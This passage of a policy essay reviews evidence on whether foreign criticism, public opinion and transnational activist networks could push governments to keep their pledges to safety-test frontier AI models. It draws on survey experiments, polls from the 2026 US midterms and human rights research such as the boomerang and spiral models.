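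Some Israelis also read that India, Nigeria and Kazakhstan were in the same tier, which brought support in the Tier 3 group back up to 45 per cent. They may have wanted Israel to stop being classed with those countries, or they may have felt less singled out. Either way, they seem to have reacted more to the insult than to the information.

These results conflict with the Paris results less than they appear to. Everyone in the Israeli experiment heard criticism, including the control group, so the 9 points measure only the effect of adding a humiliating grade to ordinary criticism. The experiment couldn't show whether the ordinary criticism had already moved some people towards tougher action. Respondents were also deciding whether to take resources from other police work, which is a bigger commitment than disapproving of a government.

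Other cases of defiance are harder to explain away. Efrat and Yair describe a 2022 experiment by Greenhill and Reiter in which Americans were less willing to end prolonged solitary confinement after learning that campaign groups had criticised it. Dislike of those groups didn't seem to be the reason. *Who Reads Criticism Matters* (Gruffydd-Jones, 2026) cites a study by Abramson, Menon and Gitlin in which criticism from non-Israelis made Israelis less supportive of efforts to improve Palestinians' human rights.

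One possible explanation is the subject of the criticism. Efrat and Yair suggest that citizens refuse to see their country as responsible for human suffering but more easily accept poor ratings on the economy or the environment. This would account for the American and Israeli results, but Koliev and colleagues found the reverse in Sweden, where criticism on human rights was more effective. Swedes may have sympathised more with the standard applied to them. The subject probably matters less than whether people already accept the critics' standard. That would also fit the larger effects among Americans who wanted climate laws.

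Foreign criticism may also be harder to dismiss when it points to a promise the government has broken than when it applies a standard set by another country. In the Paris scenario, critics could cite the government's own numerical pledge, whereas the trafficking grades rest on standards the United States wrote for other countries. None of these studies isolated the effect of a promise, so this remains a guess, but it is encouraging for pledge and review.

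Foreign criticism appears to have little effect on public opinion when the country has promised nothing. Egel, in *Catching flies with vinegar or honey?*, tested whether praise or shaming from other countries would raise public support for joining an imaginary treaty banning explosive weapons. Praise raised support, but shaming didn't. Cavari, Efrat and Yair found a similar imbalance in *Do international rankings affect public opinion?* (2024), which asked Israelis about human rights and the environment. People who learned that their country ranked high thought better of its performance, while people who learned that it ranked poorly seemed to dismiss the ranking. Criticism makes citizens choose between agreeing with the foreigner and feeling proud of their country, whereas praise lets them do both.

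Praise might therefore help persuade a reluctant country to join an AI agreement, but it is less obviously useful once the country has joined and begun to fall short. In the Paris experiment, the 5 per cent cut was already popular without foreign praise. Praising it would probably have made the government more comfortable stopping there.

### How many people would hear the criticism?

The researchers showed participants the criticism directly, and in the Paris experiments participants also had to answer questions about it. Real voters would have to find it in the news. Tingley and Tomz accept that they measured how citizens would react if they learned of foreign criticism, and that the actual effect depends on how many do. In their defence they cite Hayes and Guardino, who in 2011 reported "impressive evidence" that foreign voices are common in American news. That is reassuring for large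 foreign policy disputes, but the news may not quote foreigners on a missed emissions target, let alone a missed AI test. Even if it does, people with little interest in politics may not notice.

The effect of limited attention is easy to estimate if those who hear the criticism react like the participants and nobody else reacts at all. Each additional tenth of the public that hears it adds about 2.2 points to the 9-point incentive:

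incentive = 9 + 22 × share of the public that hears the criticism

If one person in ten hears the criticism, the incentive rises from 9 points to about 11, a change a government might not notice. To double the incentive, critics would have to reach about four people in ten. Both estimates assume that everybody already knows about the pledge and the policy, as all the participants did. Tingley and Tomz also point out that they asked about the government's conduct, and that approval of particular politicians would probably have moved less because it depends on much else.

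People who choose to read foreign criticism may also respond to it differently from people who don't. Gruffydd-Jones tested this in China by asking participants which article they would like to read before assigning them one at random. American criticism of the government's handling of Covid-19 had no effect on those who had chosen to read about it, and it made the others more favourable to their government. If people in democracies behave similarly, criticism confined to the specialist press will have little effect, while front-page coverage will reach the people most likely to resent it. But the Chinese participants were reading an attack by a hostile power on a subject about which most had already made up their minds. In the Paris experiments, criticism persuaded people who hadn't chosen to read anything, so wide publicity need not backfire.

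### Criticism of a rushed AI test

These experiments deal with climate, human rights, trafficking, prisons, weapons and Covid-19. None covered foreign criticism of the respondents' own government for its conduct on AI, so the Paris figures are only indirect evidence of how such criticism might work.

These findings suggest that a government under pressure from its leading developer would do better to rush a promised test than to skip it. For example, a government might promise the public institute 30 days with each new model but then allow only three. If Americans judged this as they judged the 5 per cent cut, 64 per cent would approve of the short test and 73 per cent of the full one. Making the developer wait the other 27 days would therefore raise approval by only 9 points. Foreign criticism could widen that gap to about 30 points among people who heard it, or to about 13 points across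 the whole public if one person in five heard it.

Critics have one advantage when a shortfall can be stated in numbers, because anybody can see that 5 per cent is less than 25, or that three days is less than 30. But a test that lasts the full month and omits the most dangerous capabilities looks complete to a voter, so critics would first have to explain what is missing. If a pledge states how long each test will last and what it will cover, foreigners can make a simpler complaint that voters can check.

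The effect of criticism on a government that skipped the test altogether is less clear. In the Paris experiment, complete inaction was already so unpopular that foreign criticism did not lower approval further. That reflects what Americans already thought about climate change. People with no settled view on AI testing might see a skipped test as neither shameful nor admirable, much as participants in the experiment saw the 5 per cent cut. Foreign criticism could then do the government considerable damage at home, but people might equally decide that the matter was none of the foreigners' business.

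The government could also reply to the criticism. It could apologise and promise to test the next model fully, which would require nothing of its developer for now. But new models appear far more often than emissions targets fall due, so voters could soon see whether it had kept its word. Or it could use the counter-narrative that the critics want their own firms to catch up, which is more plausible about AI than about carbon dioxide. Tingley and Tomz suggest that criticism may have more effect when the critics have kept their own commitments, though they didn't test this. It would be easy to dismiss criticism from a foreign government that had let its own developer release an untested model.

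## Whether voters care enough about frontier AI

Even if foreign critics convince voters that the government was wrong to skip a promised safety test, the government may not lose any votes. In surveys, most people say they want governments to regulate AI, but in an election they are choosing who should govern, and they also weigh prices, hospitals, immigration and other issues.

### From an opinion to a lost vote

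A government loses votes over a broken AI promise only if voters who hear about it and disapprove also blame the government, even though the developer that released the model is a more obvious culprit. The breach must also matter enough to outweigh their other reasons for voting as they do. Political scientists use the term "salience" for how much an issue counts with people when they judge or vote for a government.

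Salience differs from both concern about an issue and support for regulating it. Someone can worry about advanced AI and favour compulsory testing, but still decide whom to vote for based on petrol prices.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 30 per cent of voters hear about the skipped test, 70 per cent of those disapprove, half of the disapprovers blame the government, and 3 per cent of those who blame it care enough to switch parties. The government would lose about 0.3 per cent of the vote. The loss would still be below half a per cent if everyone who heard about the test disapproved, but it would be above 3 per cent if 30 per cent of those who blamed the government switched.

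Pollsters measure concern by asking, for example, whether people feel more worried or more excited about AI. They measure support for regulation by asking people to choose between policies or say whether they agree with a statement. The classic question about salience asks for the most important problem facing the country, so anyone who answers "AI" has to choose it over inflation and healthcare. Some polls set a much easier test by asking for the top five issues, or whether one particular issue was a factor in the respondent's vote.

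Most research on public opinion about AI has not measured salience. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) draws on a database of about 1,800 survey questions, the vast majority of which concern what people know or believe about AI. Dreksler, Law and colleagues warn that what people think about something doesn't translate directly into how they act.

### What people want governments to do

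*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's survey organisation. In late September 2026, 64 per cent said that AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8 per cent said too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent) said too quickly.

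*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the same poll said keeping AI under human control should be extremely or very important in the government's approach to AI. Slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. A government that excused a skipped test by pointing to a foreign rival would therefore be appealing to a goal that far fewer Americans consider important. But respondents rated each goal separately, so they never had to choose between them.

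For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns on AI regulation, asked 1,007 likely American voters in June 2026 to choose between policy options. They preferred mandatory safety and security standards to no regulation by 78 per cent to 8, and required review to voluntary review by 65 to 22. The wording may have raised support for the standards, since that option mentioned preventing AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, while the alternative left all responsibility with users. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 per cent across eight versions of the question. It was lowest for national-security testing of the most capable models, the policy closest to the promised test.

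Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, compared seven countries using a conjoint experiment, the method that Casler and colleagues used for imaginary presidential candidates. Researchers show people pairs of options whose features vary at random, then use their choices to estimate how much each feature matters. In December 2025, 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States each compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or innovation, was written by either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

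People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. This slightly understates the preference, because in about 43 per cent of pairs both proposals had the same aim, so it couldn't affect the choice. In the other pairs the gap works out at about 21 points, so people chose the safety proposal roughly 60 per cent of the time. The preference is clear but not overwhelming, and in China it fell just short of statistical significance.

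The other two features mattered about a quarter as much. Respondents in five countries preferred international rules to national ones. The exceptions were the two leading AI powers, China, where respondents preferred national rules, and the United States, where they had no clear preference. The proposals concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about views on testing frontier models. It also can't measure how much respondents care about AI, because even someone who never thinks about it has to pick one proposal from each pair.

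An earlier conjoint experiment, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv's *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, surveyed 45,135 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, India and China about global AI agreements in mid-2024. The proposed agreements varied in how many countries would take part (from 40 to 160), who would write them, how they would be enforced and which AI problem they covered. Broad participation raised support most. Respondents also preferred the UN as leader and wanted some form of enforcement, which voluntary pledges lack. When asked to rank seven AI risks, they most often put autonomous weapons or job losses first, ahead of a catastrophe threatening human existence.

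Americans may be more open to international control when asked about the most powerful AI systems. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 American adults which kind of institution they would trust to manage such systems. Respondents rated American dominance in AI as very important but preferred multinational and public-private partnerships to the US government alone.

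Voters might not trust a foreign government that criticised their own. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) reports parallel surveys in the United States and China. On AI, people in each country trusted their own government most and the rival's least, with the European Union, technology firms and research institutes in between. This suggests that if Beijing complained about an untested American model, Americans would be more inclined to believe Washington's reply. Washington's advantage is only relative, though, since just 31 per cent of Americans in an AP-NORC poll approved of how President Trump was dealing with AI.

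### Saying yes and signing a petition

All these surveys record what people say. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, also tested whether people would act. They surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Among those who had read no political message, 64 per cent said politicians should intervene on automation and AI. Almost 43 per cent of the full sample said they would sign one of three petitions on the subject, but about 3 per cent did.

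Some people may have been too tired to sign, because the petition link came at the end of the survey. Battiston and colleagues also point out that 3 per cent of the American population would be 6.8 million signatures. Still, signing takes a minute and requires no sacrifice, unlike abandoning a party whose tax policy you support.

Some respondents first read a statement by a fictitious politician. A pessimistic statement, which warned of lost jobs and promised to protect workers, raised demand for intervention by 6.7 points but did not significantly change willingness to sign. Optimistic and balanced statements each reduced willingness to sign by about 3 points. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again a couple of months later, the statements no longer had a detectable effect on policy preferences. Foreign criticism of a skipped test would resemble the pessimistic statement,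 and might likewise change what people want without leading them to act.

The statements also pulled people towards the middle, because pessimistic ones mostly moved optimists and optimistic ones mostly moved pessimists. Battiston and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why parties had not made AI a defining issue, since parties look for subjects that divide voters. If so, foreign critics may find no large party willing to repeat their complaint. The AP-NORC poll is consistent with this, as 23 per cent of Americans trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent the Republicans and 39 per cent neither. A voter who is angry about AI but thinks both parties are equally bad on it has no reason to switch.

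The study's questions were about jobs and automation, and it is now two years old. Since then, American voters have found an AI issue other than frontier risk that they will act on.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026 after a campaign in which candidates talked a lot about data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI. Poll findings on whether AI mattered to the result depend heavily on how pollsters asked the question.

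| Question | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Most important issue facing the country (NBC News, October) | AI data centres | 3% named it |
| What drove your vote (Cygnal, after the election) | AI | 1% named it |
| Five most important issues for your vote (Navigator, after the election) | Cost of living | 60% included it |
| Was it a factor in your vote (exit polls) | AI data centres | Over half called it crucial or major |

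Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), the source of the NBC figure, argues that 3 per cent is a lot for a subject that nobody would have named two years earlier. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that the founder of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, called AI "literally the bottom option". *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026) reports that the top six issues in a survey of 3,000 midterm voters by Navigator, a progressive pollster, were the cost of living, jobs and the economy, healthcare, pensions and Medicare, corruption, and immigration. Britain looks similar. When people in Britain and the United States named political issues for *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), they most often mentioned the economy and cost of living, immigration, healthcare and climate change.

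A voter can call data centres a major factor without ranking them above any other issue, so the exit polls conflict with the evidence above less than they seem to. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed having a new data centre in their area, and that most of those opponents still voted for Republican candidates.

Local ballot results look very different. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry 2026) counts 47 local measures on data centres that went to a vote. The side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, usually with about three-quarters of the vote. (Mills, using another list, gives 40 of 41.) A local ballot measure covers a single question, so voters can oppose a data centre without giving up anything else they want. A government that breaks an AI promise will rarely face a separate vote on it.

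Politicians nonetheless behaved as if the issue could hurt them. A Democratic adviser quoted by Mills noted that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania had become more sceptical of data centres as the election approached, though only Pennsylvania's governor won. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had hard-line positions on data centres in their platforms. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that well-funded groups that favoured faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. However, Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, perhaps because their Republican opponents had turned against data centres too.

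An issue that few voters rank first can still change what politicians do if they fear it will decide a close race. This gives critics of a skipped model test some encouragement. But politicians had visible reasons to expect a loss over data centres, such as packed local campaigns and lopsided votes, and they have no comparable warning about model testing.

### Frontier risk and the other AI issues

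Lundry concludes that this election was about affordability, and that data centres were the part of the issue voters could see. Voters complained mainly about the price of electricity. *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states* (Garekar, 2026) describes a Pennsylvania congressional race in which the Democrat's advertisement compared data centres with the big companies that had once "taken what they wanted" and left a mess behind. A government could satisfy these voters by refusing building permits or making developers pay for power, and still let a frontier model go untested.

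Jobs are a separate worry. A truck driver told Ortutay and Sanders that he could imagine self-driving trucks running day and night on the motorway near his home. Testing whether an AI system helps with bioweapons or attempts to escape human control would not address that worry. Parents who worry about children using chatbots also want something other than these tests, such as age limits or restrictions on consumer chatbots' responses. At the post-election discussion that Mills describes, the head of a political reform group said he understood the idea of "starting with kids", but he wanted a federal agency able to evaluate AI systems before deployment. Governments may well find it easier to adopt protections for children and go no further.

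These issues could still help frontier safety indirectly. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 57 per cent of voters preferred banning a local data centre to having one built under no AI-specific rules, but only 38 per cent preferred a ban to one built with safeguards. Some of the anger therefore seems to be about a lack of rules. The safeguards covered worker protection and transparency as well as extreme risks, however, so the 19-point drop doesn't measure concern about extreme risks alone. The eight in ten who want AI kept under human control are the best sign of a public concern specific to frontier AI. But about as many wanted the government to protect workers, and candidates could campaign on jobs without mentioning loss of control.

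### How nuclear power became a voting issue

Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI with nuclear power, where public opinion on regulation has responded strongly to perceived risk and to dramatic events. German voters, for example, had disagreed about reactors for decades before the Fukushima accident made the subject urgent in 2011.

In the autumn of 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the operating lives of German reactors. The following March a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Within days Merkel suspended the extension and ordered the oldest reactors offline. Less than two weeks later, the Greens roughly doubled their share of the vote in the state of Baden-Württemberg and took the premiership from Merkel's Christian Democrats, who had held it for more than half a century. A bitter dispute over a railway station in Stuttgart also contributed to the Christian Democrats'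 defeat. That summer the German parliament voted to close every reactor by 2022.

An accident abroad had made the danger of nuclear power easy to picture, although German reactors were no more dangerous in late March than in February. Some voters lived near a reactor, and an election was days away. They also had an obvious party to vote for, because the Greens had opposed nuclear power since the party was founded. Merkel changed course too late to win these voters back.

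Many people are already uneasy about AI, but voters do not trust any party on the subject. An AI accident might also be harder to interpret than a reactor accident. Investigators could take months to trace a cyberattack to a particular model, and the public might blame the hackers or the developer rather than the government. The government would be easier to blame if a safety test had been skipped, particularly if foreign governments had objected at the time. Even if voters had ignored that criticism when the model was released, it would then show that ministers had been warned.

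Ministers might therefore worry less about immediate disapproval of a skipped test than about this small chance of disaster. In the earlier example, losing office was a loss of 100 units for a government. If skipping the test adds 2 percentage points to the chance of an accident that would bring the government down, the expected loss is 2 units, which equals the whole figure for voters in that example. A government that thinks the model is safe, or expects to have left office before anything goes wrong, will estimate a smaller loss.

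### What would show that voters had begun to care

A rise in the share of people who think AI is moving too fast would be weak evidence that voters care enough about frontier AI, since that share is already large and has done governments little measurable harm. Pollsters could get better evidence by asking people to name the country's most important problem in their own words, and counting answers about dangerous or uncontrollable AI separately from answers about jobs and electricity bills. They would have to repeat the same question for years, including before and after any serious incident. Dreksler and colleagues found a shortage of high-quality surveys of this kind.

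Researchers could also repeat Casler and colleagues' candidate experiment with a pledge to test frontier models. If candidates who dropped the pledge lost support among their own party's voters, the government in the hypothetical case would have reason to fear losing votes. The evidence would be stronger still if a real government, with an election approaching, refused its leading developer's request to skip a test and its own polling showed that it refused for fear of losing votes.

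## Activists who appeal abroad: the boomerang and spiral models

A group that gets nowhere with its own government can look for allies abroad who have more influence over that government, so it doesn't always need voters at home to care. Political scientists have studied such appeals mainly in human rights, because people under a dictatorship often can't vote it out and may go to prison for complaining.

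### The boomerang model

The best-known account of how activists appeal abroad is Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink's *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998). In their model, a domestic group asks its government for a change and is ignored or punished, so it sends what it knows to foreign allies, such as a human rights organisation, a church or a newspaper. The allies lobby their own governments and international organisations, which then put pressure on the first government. Keck and Sikkink compared this to a boomerang because the complaint goes abroad and comes back to the government that rejected it. The domestic group knows what is happening and can speak for the people affected, while its allies have money, publicity and access to ministers.

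In their account, such networks practise four kinds of politics. Information politics means collecting credible facts quickly and getting them to people who can use them. During Argentina's military dictatorship, relatives and exiles gave Amnesty International the names of people the security forces had abducted. Symbolic politics means using an image or event to make a distant problem easy to grasp, as mothers of the missing did by marching in white headscarves outside the presidential palace. Leverage politics means persuading someone powerful to threaten something the government values. In 1978, the United States held up export finance for Argentina until the junta agreed to admit investigators from the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. Accountability politics means criticising a government by quoting its own promises. Foreign critics would be doing this if a government had promised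 an AI test and the test was skipped.

Keck and Sikkink thought campaigns were most likely to succeed on two kinds of issue. One is the denial of legal equality, such as apartheid. The other is bodily harm to vulnerable people, especially when a short, clear causal chain connects the harm to somebody responsible, as when a minister employs the torturer who hurts a prisoner.

Some statistical evidence supports the idea that activists can bring in more powerful allies. In *The impact of human rights INGO activities on economic sanctions*, Murdie and Peksen (2013) found that other states were more likely to impose sanctions on a repressive government when human rights organisations were active against it. The information these organisations produced seemed to matter more than the help they gave to local people.

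### The spiral model and the case of Chile

In *The Power of Human Rights* (1999), Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Sikkink extended the boomerang into a five-phase theory of how a government moves from repression to habitual respect for a norm. They called it the spiral model because activists appeal abroad repeatedly and should be stronger at home each time. According to Risse and Sikkink's *The socialization of international human rights norms into domestic practices*, the book compared eleven countries, including well-known successes such as Poland and apparently intractable cases such as Guatemala, and concentrated on killings, disappearances, torture and arbitrary arrest. They expected a government to first calculate what it could gain or avoid, then find itself arguing about right and wrong, and finally follow the rule out of habit.

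The first phase is repression. Little news gets out, and opponents can't gather enough evidence to make anyone demand an answer from the government. *Introduction and overview*, a 2013 reassessment by Risse and Ropp, describes this phase as usually long. It ends when a foreign network has enough information to start a campaign, so a government can prolong it by jailing or frightening everyone who might supply that information. The phase was unusually short in Chile. The armed forces under Augusto Pinochet seized power in September 1973 and killed more than a thousand people by the end of the year. Within weeks of the coup, Chilean churches had formed a committee that helped victims and recorded their cases, and Amnesty International had sent a mission.

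In the second phase, denial, foreign groups and sympathetic states accuse the government, which rejects the charges or the critics' right to make them. The opposition at home is still too weak to threaten it. Risse and Ropp regard denial as progress, since a government that answers its critics has begun to discuss the norm. Critics can move it further by keeping up pressure on something it wants. The phase can drag on if the government doesn't need its critics, or if it can turn resistance to them into a patriotic cause, as Pinochet tried to do in Chile. He cancelled a visit by UN investigators in 1975, and after the UN General Assembly condemned Chile in December 1977, he held a referendum asking Chileans to back him against "international aggression". Officials reported that about three-quarters did, though Chile had no electoral roll at the time.

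The third phase consists of tactical concessions, such as freeing a few prisoners, tolerating a demonstration or signing a treaty. The government hopes these will be enough to satisfy foreign critics, but domestic groups use the extra freedom to organise and become the main source of pressure. Risse and Ropp call the phase precarious because a frightened government may respond with relentless repression instead of further concessions. Chile's phases overlapped, since Pinochet had already freed about 300 prisoners in late 1976 and replaced his secret police with a new agency in 1977, before the referendum. In 1978 he let the UN investigators in. Disappearances fell sharply in these years. Foreign pressure probably helped, but by then the secret police had also destroyed most of the organisations they were hunting. When the economy collapsed and mass protests began in 1983, the government sent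 in troops but also let some exiles return.

A government reaches the fourth phase, prescriptive status, when it accepts the norm as binding. It ratifies treaties, changes its laws and sets up bodies to hear complaints, and its officials routinely cite the norm. A change of policy or regime can bring this about. Progress can stop at this phase if the new institutions exist only on paper. Chile ratified the UN Convention against Torture in September 1988, days before voters refused Pinochet another eight years in power. A constitutional amendment in 1989 required the state to respect the rights in treaties it had ratified, and an elected president took office in 1990.

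The last phase is rule-consistent behaviour, or lasting compliance. The norm's supporters at home still have to defeat the people who would lose by it, and they need foreign support just when foreign campaigners tend to move on. In Chile, torture and murder stopped being state policy, but Pinochet commanded the army until 1998 and a 1978 amnesty protected many of the perpetrators. In October 1998 British police arrested him in London at the request of Spanish judges, and Chilean courts later convicted many of his former officers.

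Chile fits the theory fairly well, but it was one of the cases from which Risse, Ropp and Sikkink built it, so it can't also serve as a test. Risse and Ropp report that critics accused them of assuming steady progress towards a fixed goal. In Tunisia and Kenya, two of their own cases, conditions worsened or stayed much the same while they were writing. Even where conditions improved, rulers seldom changed their minds. According to Risse and Börzel (2012), in *Human Rights*, improvements in authoritarian countries almost always came with a change of regime and a move towards democracy, with Morocco the one exception. A dictator who knew this would have good reason to refuse even small concessions.

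### How a concession made for show can trap a government

Governments make such concessions anyway because they focus on the immediate consequences, which are small, and the later ones are easier to miss. A government that signs a treaty to please foreigners can no longer argue convincingly that the subject is none of their business. Its own citizens can also quote the treaty, and it must then either tolerate them or arrest them for asking it to do what it promised.

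Czechoslovakia's communist government made this mistake in the 1970s. It signed the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which the Soviet bloc accepted language on human rights in return for recognition of Europe's post-war borders, and the next year it published two UN human rights covenants in its official register of laws. In January 1977 about 240 citizens issued Charter 77, which cited these texts and asked the government to obey them. The police harassed the signatories and jailed several, including the playwright Václav Havel, but the arrests gave foreign campaigners a new grievance, and they could quote commitments the government had signed. Havel became president at the end of 1989, almost thirteen years after the charter was issued. Charter 77 was not the only cause, since the Soviet Union had by then stopped supporting its allied governments.

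Rachel Schoner argues in *Empowering your victims* that repressive states let their citizens file complaints with UN human rights committees partly to signal commitment to the European Union. Schoner's companion paper, *Naming and Shaming in UN Treaty Bodies* (2023), describes how an organisation for families of people who disappeared in Algeria in the 1990s filed 15 complaints. Its spokeswoman told Schoner with satisfaction how much they annoyed the government. However, Schoner also quotes a press report that the UN committee had issued 44 decisions on Algerian cases and that Algeria had carried out none of them. The complaints evidently bothered the government, but not enough to make it comply.

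A concession constrains a government only if it strengthens somebody at home. A line about "safe and trustworthy AI" in a summit declaration strengthens nobody, but an AI testing institute could, even if the government founded it merely to look responsible at a summit. The institute would hire staff who want to do their jobs, and journalists would learn to ask for its reports. To excuse a developer from a test, the government would then have to overrule officials who could object or resign.

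### From commitment to compliance

Risse, Ropp and Sikkink revised their theory in *The Persistent Power of Human Rights* (2013). By then every state had ratified at least one human rights treaty, so they were less interested in why governments make commitments than in what makes them comply. Statistical research had shown that ratification by itself doesn't produce compliance, and some studies found more abuse afterwards. Risse and Ropp now described the fourth phase in terms of outputs (laws and institutions) and the fifth in terms of outcomes (what happens to people). For frontier AI, an output would be a law that sets up a testing institute, and an outcome would be a developer delaying a release because a test isn't finished.

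Risse and Börzel list four mechanisms that can move a government from commitment to compliance. Coercion includes military force and enforcement by courts. They consider incentives, meaning sanctions and rewards, more important than coercion. Persuasion covers argument as well as naming and shaming, though argument alone very rarely succeeds in world politics. The fourth, capacity-building, was missing from the original theory, which assumed governments could comply if they wanted to. For example, shaming a government that has lost control of its police won't stop the police from torturing people, but training and money might.

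The revision also set out scope conditions, or when these mechanisms should work, including regime type and state capacity. Democracies comply more often, and Risse and Börzel expected shaming to work especially well on them because respect for rights is already part of how they operate. Sanctions may backfire against a democracy, which can take them as an insult, but may work better than shaming against a dictatorship. State capacity matters for the reason just given.

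Compliance is also easier when one authority controls the conduct. A government that abolishes the death penalty only has to stop executing people, and it is easy to see whether it has. Torture in local police stations is much harder to end, since the ministers who made the promise don't run the stations. Compliance is harder still when private firms or households have to change what they do.

The last two conditions concern vulnerability. A country is materially vulnerable if others can hurt it by withholding money, trade or arms, though Risse and Börzel think sanctions alone would probably not sway China or Russia. A country is socially vulnerable if it wants good standing in a group that cares about the norm. But some governments have enough standing of their own to dispute the criticism. Several Asian states resisted Western criticism in the name of "Asian values", and after the attacks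 of September 2001 the Bush administration managed for a time to argue that the ban on torture did not fully apply. This embarrassed the administration and was also a problem for the theory, because Risse, Ropp and Sikkink had relied on democracies to set the example.

### Statistical tests of whether shaming works

Case studies tend to be about famous campaigns, so researchers have also looked for effects across many countries. Hafner-Burton, in *Sticks and Stones* (2008), used data on 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. For each year, she gave a country one point for each of three sources that criticized it: Amnesty International, the Western news magazines *Newsweek* and *The Economist*, and the UN Commission on Human Rights. She then examined abuses in the following year, controlling for earlier abuses, wealth, population, war, democracy and treaty ratification. The table shows the estimated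 change in a country's abuse score for each additional source of criticism. Higher scores mean worse abuse.

| Abuse | Scale | Change per source | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political terror overall | 0 to 8 | +0.055 | No |
| Torture | 0 to 2 | +0.047 | Yes |
| Disappearances | 0 to 2 | +0.029 | Yes |
| Violations of political rights | 0 to 6 | −0.019 | No |

A country that all three sources criticised would score about 0.14 higher on torture than one that none of them criticised, a small difference but one that means more torture. Hafner-Burton concludes that governments often improve political rights after criticism, by holding an election or passing a law, while terror continues or increases. The evidence that political rights improve is weaker than the evidence that torture increases. The improvement was not significant in her main analysis, only bordered on significance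 when she allowed for the politics of who gets criticised, and was clearer in some regions than others. She never found a clear fall in terror, even when she looked as far as ten years ahead.

She offers two explanations. Governments may be able to change a law but not how police and prison guards behave, as the revised spiral model would suggest. Or they may use terror to cancel out a reform. Zimbabwe held a presidential election in 2008, but Robert Mugabe's supporters beat and persecuted the opposition until its candidate withdrew. A government criticised over AI could do something similar, though much milder, by announcing a safety law while quietly exempting its leading developer.

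Critics also choose their targets, which makes any such study hard to interpret. Only three of the eleven countries with the worst possible terror score in 2000 were among the ten that Amnesty criticised most, which also included the United States and Britain. If campaigners criticise a country because they expect abuses to rise there, abuses may rise afterwards even if the criticism didn't cause the rise.

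Murdie and Davis (2012), in *Shaming and Blaming*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They counted criticisms of governments by more than 400 human rights organisations, and found that human rights improved afterwards, provided that either human rights organisations were also present inside the country or other states, organisations and individuals added their own pressure. This is close to what Keck and Sikkink had argued, and it may explain part of Hafner-Burton's result, since her index measured publicity and not whether anyone in the country could use it.

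Studies disagree about whether autocracies or democracies respond more to shaming. Cullen Hendrix and Wendy Wong, in *When Is the Pen Truly Mighty?* (2012), found that autocracies respond more than democracies or mixed regimes do. They reason that opposition parties and a fairly free press already expose abuses in democracies and mixed regimes, so foreign critics add little. Risse and Börzel had expected democracies to respond more, and Hafner-Burton found no difference between democracies and autocracies. If Hendrix and Wong are right, foreign criticism of a skipped AI test would matter least in a country like the United States, where journalists and opposition politicians can report the story.

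Schoner's paper on UN petitions tests the spiral model's mechanism more directly. She studied 56 repressive countries that allow their citizens to complain to the UN Human Rights Committee, whose decisions are not legally binding. Governments' respect for people's physical safety improved in the year the committee ruled that they had violated the treaty, but not after a complaint was filed. Rulings come four years after complaints on average, so the improvement is unlikely to be a reaction to the original abuse. It was confined to rulings in which a lawyer or organisation had represented the victim, about 62 per cent of the total. This fits Murdie and Davis's finding on local groups, although organisations may choose cases they think they can win.

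The effect was very small, and there was no further improvement in later years. It was also no longer statistically significant once Schoner controlled for both criticism from other bodies and fixed differences between countries. She had fewer years of data for that test, so a small effect may have gone undetected. A determined government can disregard the committee's rulings, as Belarus did with many of the 104 against it.

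Complaining can also be dangerous, because a petition identifies a government's most determined critics. Algeria banned one of its oldest human rights organisations, accusing it of giving UN experts false information. Between 2010 and 2021, repression of civic groups tended to increase in countries where UN experts had publicly taken up more of those groups' complaints, and groups named by the experts reported worse relations with their governments afterwards.

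Climate policy is a closer parallel to AI than torture is, and the results there are more encouraging. Political scientists searched news articles from 1990 to 2020 and found 12,947 cases of environmental groups criticising one of 176 countries over climate change. Countries that received more criticism were more likely to pass a climate law two years later. When criticism rose about 2.7-fold, the odds of a new law rose by a third, which would raise a 20 per cent chance to 25 per cent. The association was stronger in countries that depended heavily on trade or had signed many climate agreements, but no stronger in democracies.

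The finding about agreements supports accountability politics, since activists can hold a government to more promises if it has signed more agreements. But the researchers counted laws without measuring how strict they were, and a weak law may be another tactical concession. Hafner-Burton's results also suggest caution, because governments seem to find it easier to change their formal rules than their conduct.

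### Campaigns over autonomous weapons and frontier AI

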